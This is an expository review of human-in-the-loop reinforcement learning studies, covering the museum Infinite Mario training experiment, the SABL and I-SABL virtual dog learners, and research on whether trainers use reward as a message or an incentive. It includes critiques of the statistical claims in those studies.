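All four groups saw the performance graph from the home study, so the leaderboard added only the comparison with others. It also had less opportunity to affect training than on Facebook, where people could train for as long as they liked and the leaderboard groups did so. At the museum, everyone stopped after 15 minutes. The leaderboard ranked agents by their latest game so that people would move up and down more, but this meant one unlucky death could send a good agent to the bottom.

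Before the analysis, the researchers dropped 63 people. Five children lacked their parents' consent, one visitor lost the internet connection, one quit after five minutes, and three had never played Super Mario Bros. and could not judge Mario's play. The other 53 had misunderstood the instructions, got stuck and alternated rapidly between reward and punishment, or interrupted their relatives. Most of these 53 would presumably have trained poor agents. Dropping them may do little harm to a fair comparison of the four groups, but it leaves out nearly a tenth of the people who sat down to train, probably including many of the worst trainers.

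### What the visitors taught

In Infinite Mario, a character runs and jumps to the right past pits, walls and monsters. The player gains 100 points for finishing a level and 1 for each coin or dead monster, and loses 10 for dying and 0.01 for each time step. The three levels increased in difficulty, and a game ended when Mario died. At each step, the agent chose one of 12 combinations of moving, jumping and sprinting. It considered only the two most important objects near Mario, ranking pits first. It learned a tree of rules that applies different weighted sums of features in different kinds of situation.

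To check that the agent could learn, Li trained it himself on the first level. It reached 120 points after 12 episodes, while Sarsa needs about 500 episodes to do the same. The museum visitors' agents did much worse. The 2015 paper shows their average and median scores on a scale that ends at 60 points, although finishing all three levels would earn about 300. A typical agent therefore did not reliably finish even the first level.

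In their longer 2020 article, Li and colleagues report that scores fell into three groups, one for each level in which an agent's games usually ended. The scoring produces much of the gap between these groups, though they resemble the split between success and failure among the Tetris students. Two agents that play almost equally well can end up 100 points apart if one just clears the last pit of a level and the other just fails to.

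The average agent improved quickly at first and then got worse. The researchers attribute this to trainers attempting harder lessons. It is easy to teach Mario to run right, which earns the most points. Once he did, many people tried to teach him something harder, such as picking up mushrooms, which earns nothing. To do so they had to make him stop or turn back, and he partly lost the habit of running right. A six-year-old who wanted Mario to collect mushrooms might have succeeded and still received one of the lowest scores. The score therefore depends on both how well people teach and what they choose to teach. The same explanation had come up for the Facebook trainers. Here it is based on watching the sessions, though the researchers did not count how many people changed their aims.

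### A slight increase in feedback

The 2015 paper reports each difference between groups as an effect size r and a p value. The published numbers fit one-tailed tests of the researchers' predictions that the leaderboard would help and the instruction to use facial expressions would hurt. The last column of the table converts each result into the share of random pairs, one person from each group, in which the person from the first group has the higher value. This share is 50% if the groups do not differ.

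| Comparison | Measure | p | r | First group higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard against none (keys only) | Feedback | 0.05 | 0.10 | 56% |
| Leaderboard against none (keys and faces) | Feedback | 0.15 | 0.06 | 54% |
| Leaderboard against none (keys only) | Final score | 0.30 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Leaderboard against none (keys and faces) | Final score | 0.21 | 0.05 | 53% |
| Faces against keys only (no leaderboard) | Final score | 0.21 | 0.06 | 47% |
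| Faces against keys only (leaderboard) | Final score | 0.28 | 0.04 | 48% |

People with a leaderboard gave slightly more feedback. Two-tailed tests would double the p values, to 0.10 and 0.30, but the two comparisons differ in the same direction and together give a one-tailed p of about 0.03. For the final score, the combined p is about 0.17. The tests support only a small increase in feedback, and any effect on the agents was too small to detect, although Li, Hung and Whiteson write that competition can motivate people to train better agents.

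They also note that the leaderboard group's advantage in score was clearest in the median. The median can be misleading when scores fall into separate clusters. If 49 of 100 agents score 90 points and the other 51 score 0, the median is 0 and the mean is 44. If two more agents succeed, the median jumps to 90, while the mean rises only to 46. Real scores are less tidy, but if about half the agents in a group finish the first level, a few people can move its median a long way. The mean is the better guide here, and the means differed less.

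### What a larger sample can detect

The museum study compared 289 people who saw a leaderboard with 209 who did not, which gave it about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. The home study compared groups of about 16, so it had the same chance only if the difference was a full standard deviation. If half of the agents trained without a leaderboard finished the first level, the museum study would probably have detected an increase to 63% with a leaderboard. Two groups of 16 would probably have detected an increase only if it reached about 92%.

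Unlike the home study, the museum study can rule out the possibility that a leaderboard makes most people much better trainers within 15 minutes. For the comparison of scores in the third row of the table, the 95% confidence interval around 52% runs from about 45% to 59%. To detect an effect as small as r = 0.05 reliably, though, the researchers would have needed about 3,100 people.

These calculations treat visitors as independent, but they were not. Family members probably resemble one another in how much they play video games and how well they understood the instructions, and they also reacted to one another on the leaderboard. If scores within groups of three correlated at 0.2, the 498 visitors would provide about as much information as 356 independent visitors.

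The families may also have affected who got the leaderboard. Li and colleagues say they assigned participants at random, but a leaderboard works only if the whole group has it. If each of the 498 participants had an even chance of getting one, a split as uneven as 289 to 209 would occur less than once in a thousand times. If the researchers assigned whole groups of three or four, it would occur about once in twenty times. Exclusions could also account for some of the imbalance, but the researchers do not report them by condition.

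Since each visitor trained only one agent, even a sample this large does not separate a trainer's skill from luck.

### A significant result from the same visitors

A year later, in 2016, Li and colleagues reported a different conclusion. Using an analysis of variance, which tests several factors at once, they found that competition significantly improved the agents' learning (p = 0.035) and helped the best trainers most (p = 0.01). They repeated the claim in 2020, and later readers could easily take it as the study's result.

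The 2020 article explains where the best trainers come from. Besides competition and facial expression, the researchers added a third variable, the level an agent most often reached in its test games. They compared people with and without a leaderboard, both overall and within each level.

Comparing only agents that reached the same level is a poor way to measure the effect, because the level an agent reaches is most of its score. If the leaderboard had helped many people get their agents past the first level, this comparison would leave out that improvement. It would capture only small differences within a level, such as a few more coins before Mario dies, and these can become statistically significant because the analysis has removed the large gaps between levels. The claim about the best trainers has the same weakness as the comparison of successful Tetris students, since both rest on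 people selected by their results.

The number of tests is also a concern, as it was with the personality questionnaire. An analysis with five factors (competition, facial expression, age, gender and level) can test 31 individual and combined effects, and the researchers do not report how many they tested. The 2015 comparisons deserve more weight because they are simpler and were closer to what the team had predicted.

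### Age and gender

Li, Hung and Whiteson present their study as the first to examine the role of age and gender, and they report that the agent could learn from both children and adults. The 2015 paper has one sentence on differences by age and gender, which states, without numbers, that the effects of the leaderboard and the facial instruction "differ for females and males, children and adults".

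The only published numbers on how age or gender affected training are in the 2016 abstract. Telling people to use facial expressions had a significantly negative effect on the agents of female trainers, especially girls under 13 (p = 0.008) and those who could not train an agent to perform well (p = 0.01). The 2020 article charts how many people of each age and gender were in each condition but does not compare their scores. The abstract of Li's doctoral thesis, *Socially intelligent autonomous agents that learn from human reward* (2016), does not mention age or gender. The team has published no figures comparing how well girls, boys, women and men generally train agents.

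The finding about girls may be real. The researchers had predicted that the instruction would distract people from pressing the right keys, and young children may plausibly find it harder to do two things at once. But the same should then apply to young boys, and the abstract reports nothing about them. The effect was also strongest in people whose agents did badly, and the researchers could again identify this group only from the results.

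The groups behind this result were also small. If girls made up the same share of the children as females did of all visitors, there were about 139 of them, or 35 in each condition before exclusions, and fewer under 13. Comparing groups of this size gives only slightly more power than the comparisons in the home study had. With two genders, several age bands and three levels, the researchers had many such groups to look at, so a p value of 0.008 in one of them is not very surprising.

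Even a reliable difference between boys and girls, or between children and adults, would be hard to interpret. Li and colleagues acknowledge that skill, culture, stress and gaming experience, especially with Super Mario, may have affected the results, and they expect the large number of participants to compensate. This is reasonable for the leaderboard and the facial instruction, because random assignment spreads experienced players across the conditions. But age and gender cannot be randomly assigned. If the boys who volunteered had played more Mario than the girls, or the children more than their grandparents, a larger sample would make the estimated gender or age difference more precise without removing the effect of experience from it.

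Training as a family adds a further problem. A father and his eight-year-old daughter sat in the same room, and in half the conditions each saw the other's score. The daughter's score may depend on what her father told her and how she felt about losing to him. Separating age from family role required comparing children who trained beside adults with children who trained beside other children, which the researchers could have done with the groups they had. Asking each visitor how often they played video games would have dealt with much of the other problem.

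### Faces as a second channel

In all four conditions, visitors pressed the keys much less after the early part of training, as TAMER trainers usually do. The researchers hoped an agent could keep learning from a trainer's face after the trainer stopped pressing keys. Visitors told to use their faces pressed the keys about as often as the others, so facial expressions did not replace key presses.

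The researchers tracked 512 points on the face in the video from one second before each press to one second after. People moved their mouths more if they had been told to use facial expressions, and almost the whole face more if they had a leaderboard. The team then trained a neural network to predict from the video whether a press was a reward or a punishment, and tested it on people who were not in the training data. Its accuracy was 66% for people with neither the instruction nor the leaderboard, 70% with the instruction, 73% with the leaderboard and 78% with both, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

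The 66% is the most relevant figure for an agent that watches people who are not performing for a camera, but even that result came under favorable conditions. The network learned from 107,395 rewards and 99,702 punishments, more than 400 per person, and only had to judge the moments when someone had pressed a key. Without key presses, an agent would also have to work out which expressions were responses to its own behavior.

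To test whether such guesses could teach an agent, the researchers replaced each recorded press with the network's guess and trained new agents on the altered sessions. For people with both the instruction and the leaderboard, the agents reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents that learned from the true sign of each press, positive or negative. In the other three conditions, the guesses were only a little better than random feedback. Li and colleagues conclude that learning from faces alone is possible, but finishing the first level is worth 100 points, so even the true signs were not enough to teach these agents well. Agents trained on the original key presses, which could count for more or less, recovered from a drop in the middle of training, while those trained only on the signs did not.

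## Virtual dogs: trainers who reward, trainers who punish and trainers who stay silent

The museum visitors pressed their keys much less after the first part of a session, and a TAMER agent doesn't learn while its trainer presses no keys. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, argue that ignoring this silence wastes information. Many people who train real dogs give treats only for correct behavior, so a dog that gets nothing can infer that it did something wrong. If a trainer only scolds, silence means that the dog did well. The researchers studied which of these habits people have when training a virtual dog, and wrote a learning program that infers its trainer's habit.

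### Chasing rats out of a cornfield

A drawing of a dog stood in the middle of the screen. Every two seconds a rat came in from one of twelve points, three on each side, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. If it ran towards the rat, the rat fled. People used the keyboard to reward or punish the dog, or did nothing. They ended the session when they thought the dog had learned the task or would not learn any more.

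The program did not know which points lay on the same side, so it had to learn the right direction for each of the twelve separately, unlike in Tetris, where feedback carries over between similar boards. The dog's move had no effect on where the next rat appeared, so trainers never had to think ahead.

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) reported two studies with volunteers in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*. The volunteers came from a game design class at North Carolina State University, a computer science mailing list, a Facebook group about training dogs by positive reinforcement, and a Japanese dog forum. The larger study had 126 people, of whom 71 finished training at least one dog. The smaller study had 43, of whom 26 finished, and nearly all of them had trained real dogs. Across both studies, more than two in five volunteers never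 finished a session. The researchers used only sessions that the trainer had declared complete, so there is no record of how the other dogs were doing.

### Four habits

Loftin and colleagues classified each session by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct moves and more than half of the wrong ones. Trainers who did both were "balanced", and those who did neither were "inactive". The table also covers a later experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay.

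| Habit | After correct moves | After wrong moves | Volunteers' sessions | Paid workers' sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually reward | Usually punishment | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | Usually reward | Usually silence | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silence | Usually punishment | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | Usually silence | Usually silence | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

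The conference paper by Loftin and colleagues gives the figures as numbers of participants, but the journal article gives them as numbers of training sessions. The journal article must be right, because only about a hundred people produced the 227 sessions. Someone who trained three dogs counts three times, so 55% is the share of sessions, not of people.

Almost none of the volunteers only punished. They differed mainly in whether they punished wrong moves or ignored them. A TAMER-like program would do much worse with trainers who ignore wrong moves, because it ignores silence and so cannot rule out a direction that the trainer has silently rejected. Suppose neither kind of trainer makes mistakes and the dog picks at random among the directions it still considers possible. If the trainer punishes every wrong move, the dog makes 1.5 wrong moves on average before it finds the right direction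 for a given point. If the trainer ignores wrong moves, the dog may repeat them, and the average doubles to 3. Over twelve points, that is 36 wrong moves instead of 18.

### Dog trainers, robots and snakes

In the larger volunteer study, people with more experience of training dogs were more likely to be reward-focused, a statistically significant difference. The smaller study could not test this because only four of its participants had no experience. As expected, though, a higher share of its sessions were reward-focused, 75% compared with 44% in the larger study, when sessions were sorted by their first half.

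Experience with animals may not be what led these trainers to reward. The Facebook group was about positive reinforcement, so its members presumably already favored rewards. Someone who had trained dogs for years by scolding them would have had less reason to join. The finding is better evidence that people train a virtual dog by the method they already believe in than that practice with animals leads them to reward.

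*Learning Something from Nothing*, by Loftin, Peng and colleagues, also tested whether people punish a dog less readily than a machine. Paid workers taught the same task to a dog chasing rats, a robot collecting batteries, a snake chasing birds or an arrow chasing squares. The share of reward-focused trainers was 14% for the dog, 10% for the robot, 9% for the snake and 12% for the arrow. The paper compared the dog with the robot and the snake with the arrow, and neither difference was significant. It gives p = 0.10 for the snake and the arrow, but the published counts are so alike that p should be close to 1, so the figure may be a misprint.

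In further versions, the dog cried out when the trainer punished it. Of the 71 sessions with the cry, 17 (24%) were reward-focused, compared with 30 of the 230 sessions (13%) in which the dog made no sound. The researchers found no significant difference in their own tests, although they conclude that such features did influence people's choices. Pooling the two experiments with a cry and comparing them with the two without gives a p-value of about 0.03. That figure overstates the evidence because it treats several sessions by one worker as independent and the comparison was not planned. The researchers also could not tell whether the workers had their speakers on.

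The paid workers differed far more from the volunteers than any of these groups differed from one another. They had a financial reason to respond to everything, because they earned a bonus on top of the basic $0.25 if the dog reached 90% accuracy. The researchers also dropped paid sessions in which the dog got fewer than half of the points right. Roughly half of the workers' dogs ran a program that ignored silence, which slows a reward-focused trainer's progress, so this filter may have removed more reward-focused sessions than balanced ones.

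### The probability of silence

The researchers describe a trainer with three numbers. The error rate, ε, is the probability that the trainer mistakes a correct move for a wrong one or the reverse. The trainer stays silent with probability μ+ after a move they consider correct and μ− after one they consider wrong. The trainer judges the move before deciding whether to respond, so the probability of a reward or a punishment is a product of two probabilities, and the probability of silence is a sum of two such products. The table's examples are for a trainer who mostly punishes, with ε = 0.1, μ+ = 0.9 and μ− = 0.1.

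| Response | After a correct move | Example | After a wrong move | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ+) | 0.09 | ε(1 − μ+) | 0.01 |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ−) | 0.09 | (1 − ε)(1 − μ−) | 0.81 |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− | 0.82 | εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− | 0.18 |

A trainer who mostly punishes might stay silent after 90% of the moves they judge correct (μ+ = 0.9) and 10% of those they judge wrong (μ− = 0.1). If they misjudge 10% of moves, they can stay silent after a correct move either because they judged it correctly (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or because they mistook it for a wrong one and let it pass (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). The probability of silence is therefore 0.82 after a correct move and 0.18 after a wrong one, more than a fourfold difference. For a trainer who mostly rewards, μ+ is 0.1 and μ− is 0.9, and the two probabilities are reversed. If μ+ and μ− are both 0.1, the probability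 of silence is 0.1 after either kind of move, so silence carries no information about whether the move was correct.

The program, called SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), keeps a probability for each direction at each of the twelve points, starting at 25%. It always takes the most probable direction and updates the probabilities after the trainer responds. Suppose the dog runs left and the trainer does nothing. If the program knows that this trainer mostly punishes, the probability that left is correct rises to

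0.25 × 0.82 / (0.25 × 0.82 + 0.75 × 0.18) = 0.60.

A second silence raises the probability to 0.87. If the trainer mostly rewards and the program takes this into account, the first silence lowers the probability to 0.07, and the dog tries another direction the next time a rat comes from the same place.

Rewards and punishments mean the same thing whatever the trainer's habit. A reward is always (1 − ε)/ε times as likely after a correct move as after a wrong one, which is nine times when ε = 0.1, because the factor 1 − μ+ cancels out. SABL therefore needs to know the trainer's habit only to interpret silence, and a wrong assumption about it can be worse than none. If SABL assumes that a reward-focused trainer punishes mistakes, every silence after a wrong move makes it more confident in that move, so the dog keeps going the wrong way while the trainer waits for a correct move to reward.

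SABL also differs from TAMER in that it counts only the last press for each move, whereas TAMER adds up repeated presses. If a trainer mistakenly rewards a wrong move with three presses, a program that averages the totals needs four single punishments of that move before its average falls below zero, the value of a direction the dog has never tried. SABL needs two, and if the trainer notices the mistake in time, one press of the punishment key replaces the three rewards.

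### Working out a trainer's habit

The program starts with no information about a new trainer's habit. An extended version, I-SABL (the I is for "inferring"), estimates the habit during training from points where rewards and punishments have already made the right direction clear. For example, if the right direction is clear for four of the points, the program checks how the trainer responded to correct and wrong moves there. If correct moves earned rewards and wrong ones mostly silence, the trainer is probably reward-focused, and silence after a move at one of the other eight points suggests the move was wrong.

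I-SABL does not wait for a convenient moment to do this. After every rat it starts from a random guess at the right direction for all twelve points. Using that guess, it calculates how well each combination of μ+ and μ− would explain all the feedback so far, and with those weights it makes a better guess. It repeats the two steps until the guess stops changing. For every point, the new guess is the direction with the highest score:

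score = α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

The counts are of the responses this trainer has given when the dog ran in that direction from that point. The weight α is positive when ε is below one half. The weight β is positive if silence seems to mean approval, negative if it seems to mean disapproval, and near zero if the trainer is silent equally often after correct and wrong moves. If the program has firmly identified a trainer as reward-focused, with μ+ = 0.1, μ− = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, β is about −0.7 times α, so three silences count against a direction about as much as two punishments. If the trainer mostly punishes, three silences count in the direction's favor to the same extent.

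One line of the derivation in the journal article has μ+ where the model requires μ−. This error does not affect the result, because the term is the same for every direction and cancels in the comparison.

### Steps saved

The larger volunteer study compared SABL with two programs that treat feedback as a number. One ignored silence, like TAMER, and the other counted it as a reward of zero. SABL learned the right direction for all twelve points in 53% of sessions, the TAMER-like program in 17% and the other in 19%. SABL also needed significantly fewer moves to get three quarters of the points right, and to get all of them right.

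SABL ran in this study with equal values of μ+ and μ−, so it also ignored silence. The gain must have come from other differences between the programs, such as counting only the last press, and is not evidence that interpreting silence helps.

The smaller study is the better test, because it compared SABL with I-SABL. I-SABL learned all twelve points in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23% (p < 0.01). The two programs needed about the same number of moves to get half or three quarters of the points right, but I-SABL was significantly quicker to get all of them right, and its trainers ended their sessions sooner. Loftin and colleagues expected I-SABL's advantage to appear late, since it must learn some points from explicit feedback before it can infer the trainer's habit.

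The researchers reported the numbers of moves only in a bar chart that ends at 100 moves, or a little over three minutes of training. They also don't explain how they averaged sessions in which the dog never learned every point. If they left those sessions out, SABL's average covers only the 23% of sessions that succeeded, so the success rates are the safer comparison. But the significance tests on those rates seem to treat sessions as independent, although most of the 26 people finished more than one.

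With the same program, SABL, the dogs learned everything in 53% of sessions in the larger study but only 23% in the smaller one, where most people were dog trainers. Loftin and colleagues attribute the drop to the dog trainers' habit of rewarding without punishing, which gave SABL less to learn from. If they are right, the more experienced trainers got worse results because of this habit, and I-SABL, which accounts for it, made up most of the difference. But the groups may have differed in other ways, and the researchers did not test I-SABL on the larger one.

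Simulated trainers allowed a cleaner comparison. In one test, the agent moved around a grid of 15 by 15 squares. The trainer wanted it to reach one of 48 possible goals while avoiding one, both or neither of two kinds of obstacle, which makes 192 possible lessons. The table gives the average number of steps before the program rated the intended lesson as the most probable.

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL, assuming a balanced trainer | SABL, told the trainer's habit |
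|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 47 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | 51 |

Inferring the trainer's habit saved 84 steps with a reward-focused trainer and 115 with a punishment-focused one, and was not noticeably slower with a balanced one. I-SABL also needed fewer key presses from the punishment-focused trainer, about 15 compared with 37 for SABL with the balanced assumption. When SABL assumed the opposite of the trainer's habit, it failed to learn the lesson in most runs.

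These savings are close to a best case because the simulated trainers produced their feedback from the same formulas that the program used to interpret it. In the grid test, the program also had only three habits to choose from, and one of them was exactly right. Real people's habits can lie anywhere in between, and people press the wrong key for reasons that the model leaves out. One participant wrote about mixing up the buttons at first, and another about rewarding and punishing at the wrong moment. The researchers estimated an average error rate of 0.085 for the volunteers and 0.034 for the paid workers who taught the dog and the robot. They did not publish how much the rate varied between people.

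### When a trainer's habit changes

SABL and I-SABL both assume that a trainer keeps the same habit throughout a session. In the larger volunteer study, 122 of 144 sessions (85%) fell into the same category in their first and second halves. If the halves had been unrelated, about 44% would have matched. The most common change, in ten sessions, was from reward-focused to balanced. Perhaps these people began to punish mistakes once they expected the dog to have learned the task.

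These categories don't show some changes in how a person trains. One participant at first rewarded every correct move and ignored mistakes, then rewarded correct moves only occasionally as the dog improved. The participant's silence initially meant disapproval, but later meant almost nothing. I-SABL weighs old and new feedback equally when it estimates a trainer's habits, so it would keep counting later silences against moves the trainer was happy with.

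A habit that lasts for one session may not be a lasting trait of the trainer. The best check would be to see whether people who trained several dogs treated them all the same way. The researchers had the data to do this, since 51 people in the larger study and 18 in the smaller one finished at least two sessions, but they did not publish the comparison.

A follow-up by the same group, *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback* (Peng, Loftin and colleagues, 2015), suggests that how trainers give feedback depends heavily on the task. Thirty paid workers taught a virtual dog to carry out commands such as moving to the yellow room or pushing a blue chair into the purple one. Each command took many steps, and the dog planned its own route to whatever goal it currently thought its trainer wanted. About four in five sessions were inactive by the earlier definition, and most of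 the rest were punishment-focused. The dog often did the right thing unprompted, so people let it carry on and stepped in when it went wrong. They still taught well, as the dog learned the command in 90% of cases and 20 of the 30 people succeeded with all six of theirs.

Of the 30 workers, 26 changed how they gave feedback at least once, either during a task or between tasks. When people trained a command more than once, most changes were towards silence. In 90% of the switches from punishing mistakes to giving no feedback, the dog had already carried out the command successfully. Peng and colleagues think that these people had stopped teaching and were testing what the dog had learned. The meaning of a trainer's silence therefore depends on the stage of training as well as on the person. Researchers could remove some of this ambiguity by telling trainers beforehand what silence would mean,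 as in later experiments with Pac-Man.

SABL also assumes that every move is either correct or wrong, whatever the dog did before. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people judged the same step differently depending on how the dog had behaved earlier. Even a trainer with fixed standards may consider some moves better than others, but SABL can only become more confident that a move is correct, not record that it is better than another. This does little harm when a rat comes from the left and only one direction will chase it away. In Tetris, several placements may be acceptable and one slightly better, but SABL would have to treat the second-best placement and the worst as equally wrong.

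## Trainers who treat reward as a message

The programs that learned from the virtual dogs' trainers took a reward as evidence that a move was correct, whereas a standard reinforcement-learning program would try to collect as much reward as possible. A child who gets candy for using the toilet could likewise conclude that using the toilet is right, or that it is a good way to get candy. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to distinguish two theories of teaching. People who use reward as an incentive should arrange it so that a learner who wants as much as possible ends up doing the task, while people who use it as a message only need to indicate which actions are right and rely on the learner to understand.

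A trainer's feedback can be perfectly clear as a message and still work badly as a set of incentives.

### How a trainer can pay an agent to go in circles

Suppose an agent stands two steps from its goal, and the trainer gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back. The agent multiplies each later reward by a discount factor, γ, once for every step it has to wait. With γ = 0.9, walking straight to the goal is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and then the episode ends and the rewards stop. Stepping forward and back for ever is worth

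1 − 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.9² − 0.5 × 0.9³ + … = (1 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.89.

So the agent never finishes. But an agent that looks only at immediate reward, like TAMER, compares +1 with −0.5 at each position, steps forward twice and reaches the goal.

In this example, the agent earns more discounted reward by looping than by finishing the task whenever γ is above about 0.82. The trainer can remove this incentive by punishing a step back with −1, which cuts the loop's value to 0.53, or by giving a reward of more than about 2.1 for the last step. Either way, the trainer has to foresee the loop or notice it.

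Knox and Stone (2015), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the "positive circuits" problem. In six experiments, four of them new user studies, they found that trainers tend to give positive reward, which causes trouble for agents with a high γ in tasks that end at a goal. For such tasks they recommend learning from immediate reward only. When a programmer writes the reward, γ is rarely below 0.9, but earlier programs that learned from people had mostly used lower values, including 0.75 in Suay and Chernova's work with the Nao robot. At 0.75, the agent in the example finishes, because finishing is worth 1.75 and looping only 1.43.

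Knox and Stone also tried changing the task so that it never ends. If the agent above went back to its starting point after each success and kept counting later reward, it could earn +1 on every step, which is worth 10, and it would no longer favor the loop. In their user studies, this change reduced the problem and sometimes removed it, and agents that valued future reward then learned very successfully. The problem returned when the agent spent more of its computing on situations close to its current one, which they expect agents in more complex tasks will have to do.

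### Thirty-nine people and twenty-four dogs

In the 2015 thesis *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, Ho tested whether ordinary people create such loops. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a garden of three by three tiles. A path ran up the left side and along the top to the door of a house, and the other four tiles were flowerbeds that a dog had to avoid. From the bottom left corner, the correct route was two steps up and then two steps right. In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 single steps, one for every possible move, each taken by a different dog. They answered on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

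Ho looked for a loop in which the dog follows the path for three steps, cuts down through the flowerbeds and comes back to the start. On average, people's feedback for that loop added up to +1.20, so a dog that wanted reward would keep repeating it. The 2019 article used a stricter count that also included each person's own opinion of which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would like. By that count, 36 of the 39 people created at least one loop. Ho and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 80 people and different labels on the slider. With only physical rewards and punishments, 36 of 40 people created a loop, and with only praise and scolding, 35 of 40 did.

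These people did not favor reward overall, as their average response was practically zero (−0.03). Loops can therefore arise without a general bias towards reward, if people reward each correct step and punish the way back too lightly.

Most participants fell into two groups. One group rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. The other rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, and punished steps into the flowerbeds. The researchers call this second style "state training". The thesis counts 17 people in each group and 5 who fit neither, while the article, which uses a different measure of similarity between people, counts 15, 16 and 8. Only one person's feedback resembled a good scheme of incentives.

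State training is hard to explain with either theory. A dog that takes reward as a message would learn that forward and backward along the path are equally right. Perhaps these trainers meant to teach "stay on the path" first and the direction later. Ho and colleagues reject the idea that the trainers misunderstood the task, because only 5 of the 16 failed to mention the house when describing it beforehand. But that is nearly a third, and without the same count for the other group, it is hard to tell whether misunderstanding played a part.

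A loop is also ambiguous evidence about the trainer, who may have created it because they think of reward as a message or because they never worked out what a dog could gain over six moves. A trainer may know that a dog would accept two scoldings for four lots of praise without seeing that it could get them by walking in a circle. People who have watched a dog exploit their feedback are a better test of whether trainers treat reward as a message.

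### Rewarding a dog that already knows the way

In the next two experiments, each person taught one dog over several "game days". The dog followed a script that made it gradually improve regardless of the feedback it got. Near the end it walked the circuit through the flowerbeds.

Of the 37 trainers who saw two perfect days before the circuit, 24 still gave net positive feedback for going round it. Of the 41 who saw seven perfect days, 21 did, and the average feedback was no longer significantly above zero. During those seven days, 24 of the 41 showed no significant decline in their rewards. The other 17 significantly reduced them, but only three stopped rewarding altogether.

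The 16 people with some dog-training experience reduced their rewards much more than the other 25. The average correlation between the day and the amount of reward was −0.74 for them and −0.25 for the rest (p < 0.001). Ho made about a dozen such comparisons in that experiment, and this one would remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Merely owning a dog made no difference.

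Results for other traits were less reliable. Among the 37 people, conservatives gave less reward for the circuit than liberals (p = 0.01), but the same comparison among the 41 gave p = 0.89. Ho still describes the pattern as consistent. Owning a dog or having children made little difference in the first experiment, so Ho also suggests that people are born with a tendency to teach this way. But the experiment had only 13 dog owners and 26 others, so it could easily have missed an effect of experience. People without dogs or children may also have learned to teach this way from their own parents and teachers.

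People also read punishment as a message when they receive it. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one.

### The same trainers with different learners

In Ho's last two experiments, the dogs actually learned. Some treated feedback as a message about whether their last move was correct. Others tried to collect as much reward as possible, either by trial and error (Q-learning) or by planning ahead on a map of the garden.

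The first of these experiments had 118 trainers, and the dogs moved at random on one step in five. By the last three days, the dogs that treated feedback as a message generally took fewer steps to reach the house than the others. From the tile next to the door, they went in about 80% of the time, as often as the random moves allowed. The Q-learning dogs went in only about half the time, and the planning dogs never settled on going in. Their trainers kept giving much the same rewards as everyone else.

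The second experiment, with 175 trainers, removed the random moves and added two "optimistic" dogs, which at first expected high reward from every move. The table covers 174 of the trainers and counts those whose dog walked the right route without a detour on at least one of the ten days.

| How the dog treated feedback | Trainers with a perfect day |
|---|---|
| Message, with any behavior equally likely to be the goal | 31 of 31 |
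| Message, with the trainer assumed to like or dislike certain tiles | 26 of 28 |
| Reward to collect, by trial and error | 26 of 30 |
| Reward to collect, by planning | 21 of 30 |
| Reward to collect, by planning, optimistic | 10 of 25 |
| Reward to collect, by trial and error, optimistic | 2 of 30 |

How much trainers differ therefore depends partly on what they are training. Everyone who trained the first dog succeeded, so success did not distinguish good trainers from bad ones. Nine of the 30 people who trained the ordinary planning dog failed. The result in the last row probably has little to do with loops. That dog had to try many moves before its high expectations came down, and it had at most 100 steps.

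Several trainers wrote afterwards that the dog had been trying to get more rewards out of them, and that they had changed how much they gave. Ho found that trainers of the reward-collecting dogs had cut their rewards for the intermediate steps by the time of the first perfect day. However, the analysis includes only people who got a perfect day. Because a planning dog takes the direct route only when the feedback leaves no loop that it prefers, these trainers almost had to have changed their rewards. Those who failed may have carried on as before, so this is evidence that people can switch, but only weak evidence about how many do.

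One question did predict success with the reward-collecting dogs. People who preferred a 15% chance of a million dollars to a certain $500 did better (p = 0.018). Ho takes this as a sign of more deliberate thinking, but the same question did not predict anything in the earlier experiments that reported it.

### Feedback that depends on what the dog did before

The trainers who cut their rewards as the dog improved were judging its moves against its past behavior. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with another virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow tile by the shortest route that avoided some green tiles. They told people that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two rounds, the "bad" dog walked straight through the green tiles, the "alright" dog took a safe detour, and the "good" dog took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the safe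 detour. The table gives people's feedback for the first step of that round, on a scale from −50 to 50.

| Dog's earlier behavior | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People whose dog had been bad typically praised a step that the others typically scolded. The "bad" group's feedback differed significantly from that of each of the other two groups (p < 0.01). The evidence that its feedback was positive in itself is weaker, because it comes from a one-sided test with p just under 0.05. The paper does not state how many people took part.

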